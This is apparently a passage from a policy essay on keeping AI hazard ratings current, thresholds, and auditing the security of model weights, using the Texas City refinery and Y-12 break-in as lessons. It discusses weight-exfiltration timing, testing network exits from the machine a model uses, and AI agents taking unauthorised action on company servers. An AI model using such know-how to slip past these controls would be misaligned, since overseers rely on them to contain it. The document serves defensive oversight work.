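
On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid escaped through the relief system and out of an open stack, and the vapour cloud ignited. All the dead had been in or around trailers, which BP had placed nearby for the convenience of people working on a different unit. The board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005) puts the nearest trailers 121 feet (37 metres) from the release.

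In 2002 the refinery revalidated its study of where buildings could safely stand, and the next revalidation was due in 2007. The trailers arrived in between, so no scheduled revalidation would have covered them until 2007. The unit's own hazard analysis dated from 1993, and teams revalidated it in 1998 and 2003. None of the three versions included the danger of overfilling the tower. The 1998 team did not address two incidents from 1994 involving the same relief equipment, and the 2003 team left out one from 1999.

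The management-of-change procedure should have covered the trailers. In September 2004 staff completed a form for the first one, a double-wide office. The procedure required a further siting analysis because the trailer would be within 350 feet (107 metres) of a process unit. Nobody on the team had learned how to do one. They attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured the trailer's distance from a warehouse. The unit's superintendent never approved the change, but contractors moved in that November. Early in 2005 BP added nine more trailers with no review at all, although its workbook required users to assess a cluster of trailers as one building.

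In 2003, BP's studies also showed that explosions could reach trailers in some parts of its refineries, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no evidence that anyone at Texas City had resolved the concern. In September 2004, the same month as the trailer form, an email from another refinery described weaknesses in the workbook. One was that it averaged occupancy over a year, which made a trailer that was crowded for two months look nearly empty. Texas City dismissed the warning because its checklist called for a distance of 350 feet, but that rule allowed anything closer as long as it was analyzed.

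After the explosion, BP set exclusion zones and barred occupied trailers from areas where explosions could harm people, even if the trailers had to go outside the refinery. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Urgent Recommendations to U.S. Petrochemical Industry* called for minimum safe distances across the industry. A fixed prohibition is cruder than an analysis, but it still works when the analysts lack training. For a model rated Critical, the equivalent would be software that blocks the connection of any tool missing from the model's current assessment.

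### What makes an AI rating out of date

Carlucci and colleagues count it as a hazard when safeguards do not match the abilities or autonomy of the model in use. This can happen even if no one changes the safeguards.

| What changes | Why the rating may be wrong | When to review it |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model may have abilities that testers never saw | Before anyone uses the new checkpoint |
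| Better tools | The same weights can complete harder tasks | When staff add a tool, or someone publishes a better technique |
| More computation per answer | Longer reasoning or more attempts can turn failure into success | When the limit rises or the price falls |
| Wider permissions | A mistake or an attack can reach more systems | Before granting the permission |
| Stronger attackers | The security level assumed a less capable thief | After a relevant incident or threat report, and on a fixed date |
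| Comparable open-weight models | Restrictions may prevent less harm, while attackers gain a new tool | After each major release |

The operator controls most of the first four changes and can require a review before making them. Attackers and open-weight models change without its involvement, so it has to monitor those changes. Few companies commit to doing so, as discussed in the section on rating. Stelling and colleagues point out that safeguards may need updating even if a model's abilities stay the same.

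Cheaper computation can change a rating without any technical advance. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, and the attacker can afford only one. If the price of an attempt falls to a twentieth, the attacker can make 20 on the same budget. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success rises to 64%. The assessor should therefore record the success rate, the price of an attempt and the attacker's assumed budget.

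Better testing can also show that a rating was wrong from the start. In a 2024 review of its first year under its scaling policy, Anthropic found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. It thought a substantial underestimate was unlikely. An operator that finds such a gap should treat it as a discovery and investigate within days, because the model may already be in a zone with too little protection.

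Small changes also add up. If six updates each raise a model's success rate by a fifth, together they roughly triple it, although none looks important alone. Reviewers should therefore compare the model with the version that last had a full assessment, not with last week's version. This counts the updates together, like the rule in BP's workbook that staff should count a cluster of trailers as one building.

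### Working out a review date

The best-known measure of how quickly AI abilities grow is METR's 50% time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, every 131 days since 2023, and about every 196 days since 2019. In March, METR corrected a modelling problem, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and Anthropic estimated roughly four months.

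More data may not soon show which doubling time is right, because the newest models have time horizons beyond the 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably. An operator should therefore try several doubling times and see how much the review date changes.

Suppose a developer's best model can handle one-hour tasks, and the threshold for stricter controls is four hours, which is two doublings away. The developer's models would reach the threshold in eight months if the task length they can handle doubles every four months, or in 178 days, about six months, if it doubles every 89 days.

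A review on that day would be too late, because the first measurement may have been too low and new controls take time to install. Let *d* be the doubling time, *m* the measured task length and *T* the threshold. Let *e* be the factor by which the measurement might be too low, and *s* the time needed to test the next model and tighten the zone. The review should begin after

*d* × log₂(*T* / (*e* × *m*)) − *s*

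If the true task length could be 1.5 times the measured one, the distance to the threshold shrinks from 2 doublings to about 1.4. The table also allows 45 days for testing and new controls. Both margins are assumptions that an operator should replace with its own.

| Doubling time | Threshold reached, no margin | Threshold reached, allowing for error | Start the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Day 178 | Day 126 | Day 81 |
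| 4 months | Day 244 | Day 173 | Day 128 |
| 196 days | Day 392 | Day 277 | Day 232 |

A cautious operator would choose day 81 and count from the day of the test rather than the day someone signed the report. If the formula gives zero or less, the operator should begin the review and apply the stricter controls at once. The formula doesn't work for a model whose horizon is measured only as "at least 16 hours", because the distance to the threshold is unknown.

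The 89-day doubling time describes progress across successive new models, not changes in a finished one, so the calculation suits a rating for a developer's latest models as a group. A finished model becomes more dangerous through better tools, more computation and wider permissions. METR's series gives no rate for these, so the operator has to retest the model with the best tools available at the time. Because progress also comes in jumps, the calculated date is a deadline, and a new model needs its own test even if it arrives on day 10.

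Anthropic's first policy included a similar margin, calling for tests that would leave a sixfold buffer for further scaling. At the ninefold yearly growth Anthropic uses as an illustration, that buffer would last about ten months. In one area, however, the tests were not designed to establish the buffer, and the company conceded that its methods could not predict one with confidence. This difficulty is a good reason to choose wide margins and to treat the date as a deadline rather than a forecast.

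### Compute thresholds that stay still

A threshold in FLOP also becomes outdated because developers learn to get the same result from less computation. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a result that took 10^26 FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10^25 a year later and 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. A developer could then match a model that once met California's SB 53 threshold of 10^26 with a training run only just above the European threshold of 10^25. After about 25 months, the computation needed would fall below the European threshold too.

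Threefold is a plausible but imprecise rate. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months implies a yearly improvement of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. After a year, the 10^26 result could therefore require between 1.9 × 10^25 and 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate covers only training and leaves out gains from extra computation while a model is answering.

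It seems better for a regulator to leave the threshold alone for a year or two and use it only to decide which models must undergo capability tests. To keep catching models of the same ability at a threefold annual rate, the regulator would have to halve the threshold roughly every seven and a half months. Each cut would bring in more developers, including many whose models are harmless, and companies would struggle to plan a long training run if the threshold might change before the run ended. With a fixed threshold, the regulator would also need a second way to test smaller models when there is evidence that they are dangerous.

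### What the companies have promised

Anthropic relies most visibly on the calendar. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's commitment to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that Anthropic judges could pose significant additional risks. In May 2026, Anthropic refined its rules for updating a single model's risk assessment between reports. Given the dates in the table, three months is a reasonable interval at the fastest doubling time, but six months would be too long.

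Anthropic has sometimes acted without a clear test result. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a promise is useful when testers can no longer measure whether a model has crossed a threshold, because it requires the extra analysis regardless of that measurement.

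OpenAI relies more on changes to a model, and a major one can trigger a new assessment. With GPT-6 Astra, it tightened controls before it had confirmed the Critical rating, which was closer to DOE's discovery process. DOE would also have wanted the restrictions first and the full evaluation within weeks, but it can reject its contractors' conclusions.

None of these commitments covers all six causes of ageing in the table. An operator that borrows from both companies would have a fixed review date to catch changes in the outside world, a review before each change it makes itself, and a deadline for investigating bad news. The deadline is the easiest to neglect, because a warning can arrive as an email that nobody has a duty to answer.

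### Lowering a rating

An operator should also lower ratings that have become too high, because unnecessary restrictions waste money and deny help to legitimate users. Lowering a rating requires evidence gathered as carefully as the evidence for raising one. Under the Department of Energy (DOE) guide, a contractor can impose restrictions without approval but must submit a safety evaluation before lifting them. If the problem goes beyond what DOE had approved, DOE must also agree to lift them. An AI company could likewise let any assessor raise a rating but require someone who does not depend on the model's release to approve a reduction.

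A test in which every attack fails is not always enough to lower a rating. In the earlier worked example, an assessor rated a distilled model and a large cluster Critical as a precaution, because the model had failed 500 attacks on hardened targets but the cluster could make 100,000 attempts a day. Suppose the model now fails 10,000 more. The assessor can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.03%, but a rate that high would still mean 30 successes a day on the cluster. To be equally confident of fewer than one a day, the assessor needs about 300,000 failures in a row, which would take the cluster three days. The test targets would also have to resemble the ones that matter.

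Repeated testing can wrongly lower a classification. If a model that belongs in the higher category has a 20% chance of passing each test, and the operator retests it every month until it passes, there is a 93% chance that it will pass within a year. The operator should therefore count all the results, including earlier failures, and explain what has changed since the last test. Possible reasons for a lower rating include a better test that resolved the original doubt and a change to the system that removed a dangerous combination, such as moving the cluster to a separate network. Training the model to refuse is a poor reason, because the rating describes the model without its safeguards.

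The strongest outside reason to lower a classification is that anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous ability. Restricting another such model protects few people while still burdening honest users. The assessor should test the public model on the specific dangerous task, with the same tools and budget, because two models with the same general score may differ greatly at writing exploits. The assessor should also account for abilities that outsiders can add by fine-tuning the public model.

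A public equivalent of a restricted model reduces the danger from theft and misuse, but not the danger that the restricted model takes unauthorised action. An agent with access to a company's servers can do the same damage whether or not a similar model is available for download. The company could therefore relax its protection of the weights while keeping its limits on the agent. It might also need stronger protection for its other assets, since attackers can use the public model against them.

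Comparison with public models can also weaken standards gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could lead to a collective decline. If each company may release a model 10% more capable than the best public one, eight successive releases more than double the capability available to everyone. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, so a new open-weight model would not lower a biological rating. However, a fixed baseline may keep a restriction in place after it has stopped preventing much harm.

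### The open-weight lag and the one step nobody can reverse

The time it takes open-weight models to catch up with the best closed ones limits how long a restriction is useful. Estimates of this lag vary widely, partly because the methods differ. In 2024 Epoch AI found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average at about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Neither figure measures dangerous abilities directly. Developers of open models may also concentrate on well-known tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is for an unusual task such as attacking a hardened system.

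If open-weight models lag a company's restricted model by three months, defenders have about three months to use it before attackers can download an equivalent. If the lag is a year, slower and more careful vetting makes sense. Instead of relying on an average, the company can measure the lag for its own threshold by running the same dangerous-capability test on every major open-weight release. It would then know when its restriction had lost most of its value.

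If the company lowers the rating, it can relax controls in stages. It might first give access to more staff, then admit more outside users, and then offer the model to the public through its own servers. It can stop or reverse any of these if monitoring reveals a problem. Publishing the weights should come last, because nobody can recall the copies.

The evidence for publication also has to hold for longer. A model on the company's servers needs to stay below the threshold only until the next review, perhaps 81 days away. No later review can restrict a published model, and outsiders will go on improving it with tools and techniques that don't exist yet. An assessor who finds that a model is just below the threshold today has a reason to keep it on the company's servers, but not to publish it. Waiting a few months usually does less harm than publishing by mistake, although the delay does hurt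 researchers and small companies that need to run the model themselves.

### Reviewing often without rewriting the rules

Frequent reviews can produce worse evidence. In 2023 Anthropic set a three-month interval for evaluations, and by October 2024 it had missed one deadline by three days. It said the delay had helped its teams draw out more of the model's abilities. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. The reason is legitimate, but a longer interval also gives a model's abilities more time to exceed its classification. Running quick automated tests every month and a full assessment less often would avoid much of this conflict.

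Frequent tests also raise more false alarms. If a test wrongly signals danger 5% of the time, running it monthly gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. After an alarm, the operator can tighten easily reversed controls and repeat the test before changing the rating. According to the Department of Energy, adopting a new analysis method does not start the discovery process unless it becomes apparent that the existing analysis may be inadequate. An AI operator could apply the same rule to new benchmarks, so that each newly published one doesn't reopen every rating.

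Changing the rules is more damaging than changing a rating, because outsiders can no longer tell whether the model became safer or the standard became weaker. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) revised the definition of an unreviewed safety question after 17 years of experience. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026. Some were small clarifications, and the company publishes a changelog, which makes the revisions easier to judge. Even so, a commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to version 3 by complaining that employees had presented the earlier policy as an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

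The law can make this worse. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. A company that expects to miss a commitment may find it cheaper to rewrite the commitment than to meet it.

Rules that never change are dangerous too. In 2002, the Texas City refinery revalidated its siting study using a workbook from its previous owner, Amoco, although BP had adopted new risk criteria. Damage from the later explosion showed that the workbook had underestimated how vulnerable people in trailers were. An operator should therefore revise a bad rule, but rate its current models under both the old and new versions and publish both results. If a model is Critical under the old rule and High under the new one, the stricter controls should stay until someone has justified the difference with evidence about the model.

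## Auditing and enforcing the zones

An audit lets an outsider challenge an operator that otherwise rates its own models, surveys its own zones and sets its own review dates. Enforcement gives the operator a reason to act on the findings. Other dangerous industries have decades of experience with both, including some instructive failures.

### What RAND learned from other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared American programmes that make private organisations protect dangerous or sensitive things, from nuclear reactors to card payments. The study gives the number of programmes as seven but lists eight. The team also reviewed published work and held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. Few of them worked at AI companies at the time, and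 some federal officials were reluctant to talk during the change of administration. Little security data on the regulated organisations is public, so the study could not establish which programme protects best and is more useful for understanding how programmes fail.

Each programme had four elements, and compliance suffered where one of them was weak.

| Element | A case in which it was weak |
|---|---|
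| Institutional capacity | The office that enforces health-privacy rules at more than a million organisations was at one point down to 60 investigators |
| Security requirements | The government left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites unchanged for more than a decade |
| Verification | Defence contractors certified their own security until a 2019 audit found missing basics such as multifactor login |
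| Enforcement | Until Congress acted in 2005, the electricity industry's own standards body could not compel companies to follow its rules |

The chemical programme applied to sites that held more than a set quantity of dangerous chemicals. Each site assessed its weaknesses and wrote a plan for meeting 18 security outcomes, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Government inspectors reviewed the plan and worked with the site to improve it. A university that kept its chemicals in one building could control that building's doors instead of fencing the campus. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it.

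Nuclear plants have to report performance figures and security events to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). These reports help the NRC decide where to inspect, but they don't replace inspections. The NRC sends more inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems. It can also suspend or revoke a plant's licence, and it publishes its enforcement actions.

Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to govern the security of AI developers. The ratings are the team's judgement.

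| Option | How it works | Security | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress makes security mandatory for developers of high-risk models | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet a standard to supply federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards and certifies members | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
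| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures, and agencies share intelligence and expertise | Low | Low | Low |

The study leaves the choice to policymakers, because it depends on how dangerous they think the models are. Its sketch of government-enforced standards includes inspections, government penetration tests and the power to halt training. But the sketch sorts developers by training compute. The developer of the distilled model that rated High in the earlier worked example would therefore be in the lowest tier and could certify its own compliance.

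### Three intruders at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores highly enriched uranium for the US nuclear weapons programme. Its security budget for the 2012 fiscal year was about $150 million. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and defaced the wall of the uranium building.

According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012), the alarms worked, but almost everything after them failed. A fixed camera covering where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. A movable camera showed them, but the officer operating it did not notice. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards heard hammering on the wall and assumed it was maintenance. The first officer to arrive told investigators that he noticed the activists only when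 they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

Y-12 staff had tested the equipment, but they checked only that each device delivered a "feed", not that all its features worked. One feature had been broken for an unknown length of time. If it had worked, guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone.

Federal officials got no warning from the paperwork. They based their quarterly reports on the contractors' self-assessments, and headquarters based its high ratings on those reports. Officials also received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody worked out the faults' combined effect. Some believed they could not order repairs as long as the contractor had a "compensatory measure" in place, such as sending a guard to look when a camera was out.

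In May 2012, two months before the break-in, another review found a high probability that Y-12 would detect intruders. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General did not dispute this, but pointed out that the review covered only the alarm system. Detection is the first of several steps that all have to work. Suppose that sensors detect 95% of intruders, guards correctly interpret half of the alarms, and they respond in time to 80% of those. The site then stops 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 38%, of intruders. A data centre has the same problem if its software flags a suspicious transfer and the person on call mistakes it for a backup.

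### Reading the records and testing the barrier

In a document audit, the auditor compares the operator's records with the requirements. In a performance test, someone tries to get past the barrier while the auditor watches and measures the result. Suppose people must lose access to the weights when they leave the company. A document audit checks the written procedure and a sample of completed forms. In a performance test, the auditor picks someone who left last month and has an engineer try to reach the weights from that person's account.

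Document audits are cheap and can cover every zone, so auditors can sensibly use them to choose what to test. They can also reveal that the operator has no rule at all. A performance test covers one barrier on one day, and the test can be faulty. Mitch and colleagues cite an evaluation in which some scanners used to check the security of businesses handling card payments missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. An auditor should therefore calibrate a test before using it, as a surveyor would.

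### Mock attacks

The most demanding performance test at a nuclear plant is a force-on-force exercise. A team of mock attackers tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation, and the plant's guards try to stop them. Both sides carry weapons fitted with lasers instead of live ammunition, and referees decide who has been hit. Other guards protect the plant during the exercise. The NRC runs these exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, with attackers who match a defined level of threat.

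These exercises test the sensors, the guards and their communications together, but plants know the date in advance, and defenders have sometimes known more. Before a mock attack at Y-12 in June 2003, two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of the planned scenarios. After the 2012 break-in, federal inspectors returned to Y-12 to test the guards' knowledge. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reports that a copy of the test turned up in a patrol vehicle the day before the guards were to take it. Many employees had received the questions and answers, and the inspectors had to rewrite the test. Investigators found no evidence of an attempt to cheat, though they doubted some of the testimony.

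The counterpart for a weight enclave is an authorised penetration test that targets a dummy weight file. The person responsible for the enclave signs a document that lists the permitted systems, dates and methods and names someone who can stop the test at any moment. Only the signatory and a few others on the defending side should know about the test.

The testers should make one attempt from outside and another from inside, using an ordinary employee's or AI agent's account. The second shows what happens once an intruder gets past the outer defences. The auditor records when the testers got in, when the first alert appeared, when someone acted on it and when the transfer stopped.

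Detection and response times show whether the defence is fast enough. At 1 megabit a second, a 16-gigabyte distilled model takes about 36 hours to copy out. If an alert appears after 20 hours and staff need another 10 to cut the connection, they stop the theft with about 6 hours to spare. If the same alert appears on a Friday night and nobody acts for 24 hours, the thief gets the whole file.

A few failed attempts to breach a zone prove little, as with failures in a capability test. After ten independent failed attempts, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 26%. The testers also have to be as skilled as the attackers the zone should stop, who at SL4 or SL5 are state attackers. Mitch and colleagues suggest using specialists from the National Security Agency or the government's cybersecurity agency, who already test defence contractors free of charge.

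### What the laws require

The main laws mostly require developers to describe their security, rather than to reach a set level such as SL3.

| Law | Security of weights | Outside checks | Main duties start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Adequate" cybersecurity for models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure | Through a voluntary code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
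| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Describe any use of outside assessors | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | Independent audit every year | January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

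The EU's July 2025 code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who sign it must state which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The code also requires independent evaluators to test the most capable models, with exceptions, including one for developers who searched early and could not find anyone qualified.

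The three state laws have similar thresholds, covering models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and placing most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, sees them as an emerging national standard for transparency. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York law. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state but would not oblige developers to hire one. Anyone relying on the bill should first check its status.

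The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the auditor to be competent in the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any important deviation and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

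Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audit as part of a shift towards making companies demonstrate that their processes work. The Act allows for this but doesn't guarantee it, because it gives the auditor access to materials without specifically requiring a penetration test or any other performance test. The auditor also measures the developer mainly against the developer's own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments to be audited against.

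The Act's reporting rule has a larger gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign agency's theft of a model's weights would not qualify if the agency had not yet harmed anyone with them. California's law has the same limit. This seems a mistake, because a report is most useful before the thief has used the model.

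The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million fine is 0.015% of that revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about having to publish a bad audit.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of this.

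This list is reasonable, and it covers performance because the outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work as intended. But Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. A company could therefore satisfy the accord with either a thorough mock attack or a consultant's reading of its policies.

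Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further and promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic says they will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and talk to staff. Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that researchers from METR have received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to leave out information such as customer data, but METR may state publicly that it has done so.

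OpenAI's arrangements were less settled in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors when it fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whichever account is right, the case may make other employees wary of talking to evaluators, which would make placing evaluators in the company's offices much less useful.

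### The case for self-regulation

Developers have good reasons to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable property. The largest companies can pay for strong security and often know more about their systems than any regulator. They can also change a control within days, whereas an official rule may take years. The unchanged guidance for chemical sites shows how outdated a government standard can become. Strict rules could also keep small companies out of the market and slow American developers while their Chinese competitors face no such rules. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, but NIST's data-centre draft and the SL5 Standard are both unfinished.

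The argument is strongest for ordinary theft, because the company bears much of the loss. It is weaker for a model that could help someone attack hospitals or build a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Competition also discourages a company from slowing down for security when its rivals do not. Mitch and colleagues found that self-assessment alone was not enough in other industries. When health regulators began auditing organisations without waiting for a complaint, they found widespread failures to comply.

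Industry rules can work if somebody has the power to enforce them. Card companies and banks can enforce their own security standard on businesses because those businesses need to accept card payments. AI developers have no comparable leverage over one another. The best use of self-regulation is probably to write and test technical standards that a government can later enforce, as happened with the electricity grid.

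### Independence, expertise and secrecy

An auditor may hesitate to fail an operator that chooses and pays it, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, because the operator can hire someone else next year. Other business between them makes this worse. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Illinois Act bans a "financial interest" but does not define the term, so it is unclear whether such a commercial partnership would break the rule.

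The nuclear industry faced a similar dispute after it chose the security company Wackenhut in 2004 to manage the mock attackers in force-on-force exercises. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at nearly half of the country's nuclear plants. A better arrangement is for a regulator to assign the auditor for a fixed term and pay it from a common fund. Illinois already has part of this arrangement, because it will charge large developers for the cost of administering the Act.

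Few people are qualified to audit a weight enclave, which requires an understanding of network security, accelerators, physical protection and the behaviour of AI agents. Those who are can earn more at the companies they would audit. Many of the evaluators now in demand are small nonprofits. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so one well-funded team of specialists could visit them all.

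In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers said that test results are often a poor guide to how a model will behave in other settings. Even skilled auditors can therefore check a door or an exit limit more reliably than a model's intentions, and the report should keep the two kinds of audit separate.

Secrecy is partly justified, because a thief could use a full audit report to find weak barriers. Illinois lets developers make auditors read documents on site and forbid them to take notes or copies. This protects the documents but makes the auditor's work harder to check later. State officials are entitled only to a redacted report. It would be safer to give a few cleared officials the complete version and to publish the scope, the date, the kinds of test and the number of unresolved serious faults. Auditors should also be free to list publicly what they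 were not allowed to check, as METR can at Anthropic for information it has to leave out.

### A checklist for judging an operator

The auditor, and not the operator, should choose the samples and the times of the tests.

| Records to request | Test to witness | Answer that should fail the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratings, with their evidence and review dates | Staff repeat one dangerous-capability test with the safeguards off | "We rated it with the filters on." |
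| Register of weight copies | Staff locate five copies from the register, then search a server that should hold none | "We don't know how many copies there are." |
| Network map and exit records | An engineer tries each exit from the machine the model uses | "The design makes that impossible, so we've never tried." |
| Everyone and everything with access to the weights | An engineer tries the accounts of a former employee and a finished AI agent | "Nobody is sure what that account is for." |
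| Safeguards that are broken or switched off, with dates | Staff disable one sensor without telling the people on duty, and the auditor times their reaction | "It's been out for months, but someone keeps an eye on it." |
| Alerts from a weekend the auditor picks | A mock theft of dummy weights, without warning | "The alarm went off, so the system worked." |
| Changes since the last hazard rating | Staff trace one new agent tool back to the review that approved it | "It was too small to need a review." |
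| Faults from earlier audits | Staff repeat a test that failed last time | "We fixed that by rewriting the policy." |

A long list of faults that the operator found itself is often a better sign than a clean record. Y-12, for example, had excellent reports until activists broke into the site. The auditor should worry more about faults that staff knew about but didn't fix, or that several people could have noticed but nobody did.

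Mitch and colleagues suggest giving a developer perhaps 90 days to correct a moderate fault and 30 days for a critical one. Thirty days is reasonable for rebuilding an alarm system but far too long to leave weights behind an open network exit, since someone could copy out a 2-terabyte file in under five hours at 1 gigabit a second. The operator should close the exit or take the weights offline the same day, then use the 30 days to find out why the exit was open. Before leaving, the auditor should ask who has the authority to order this at night, and should fail the operator if nobody can name the person.
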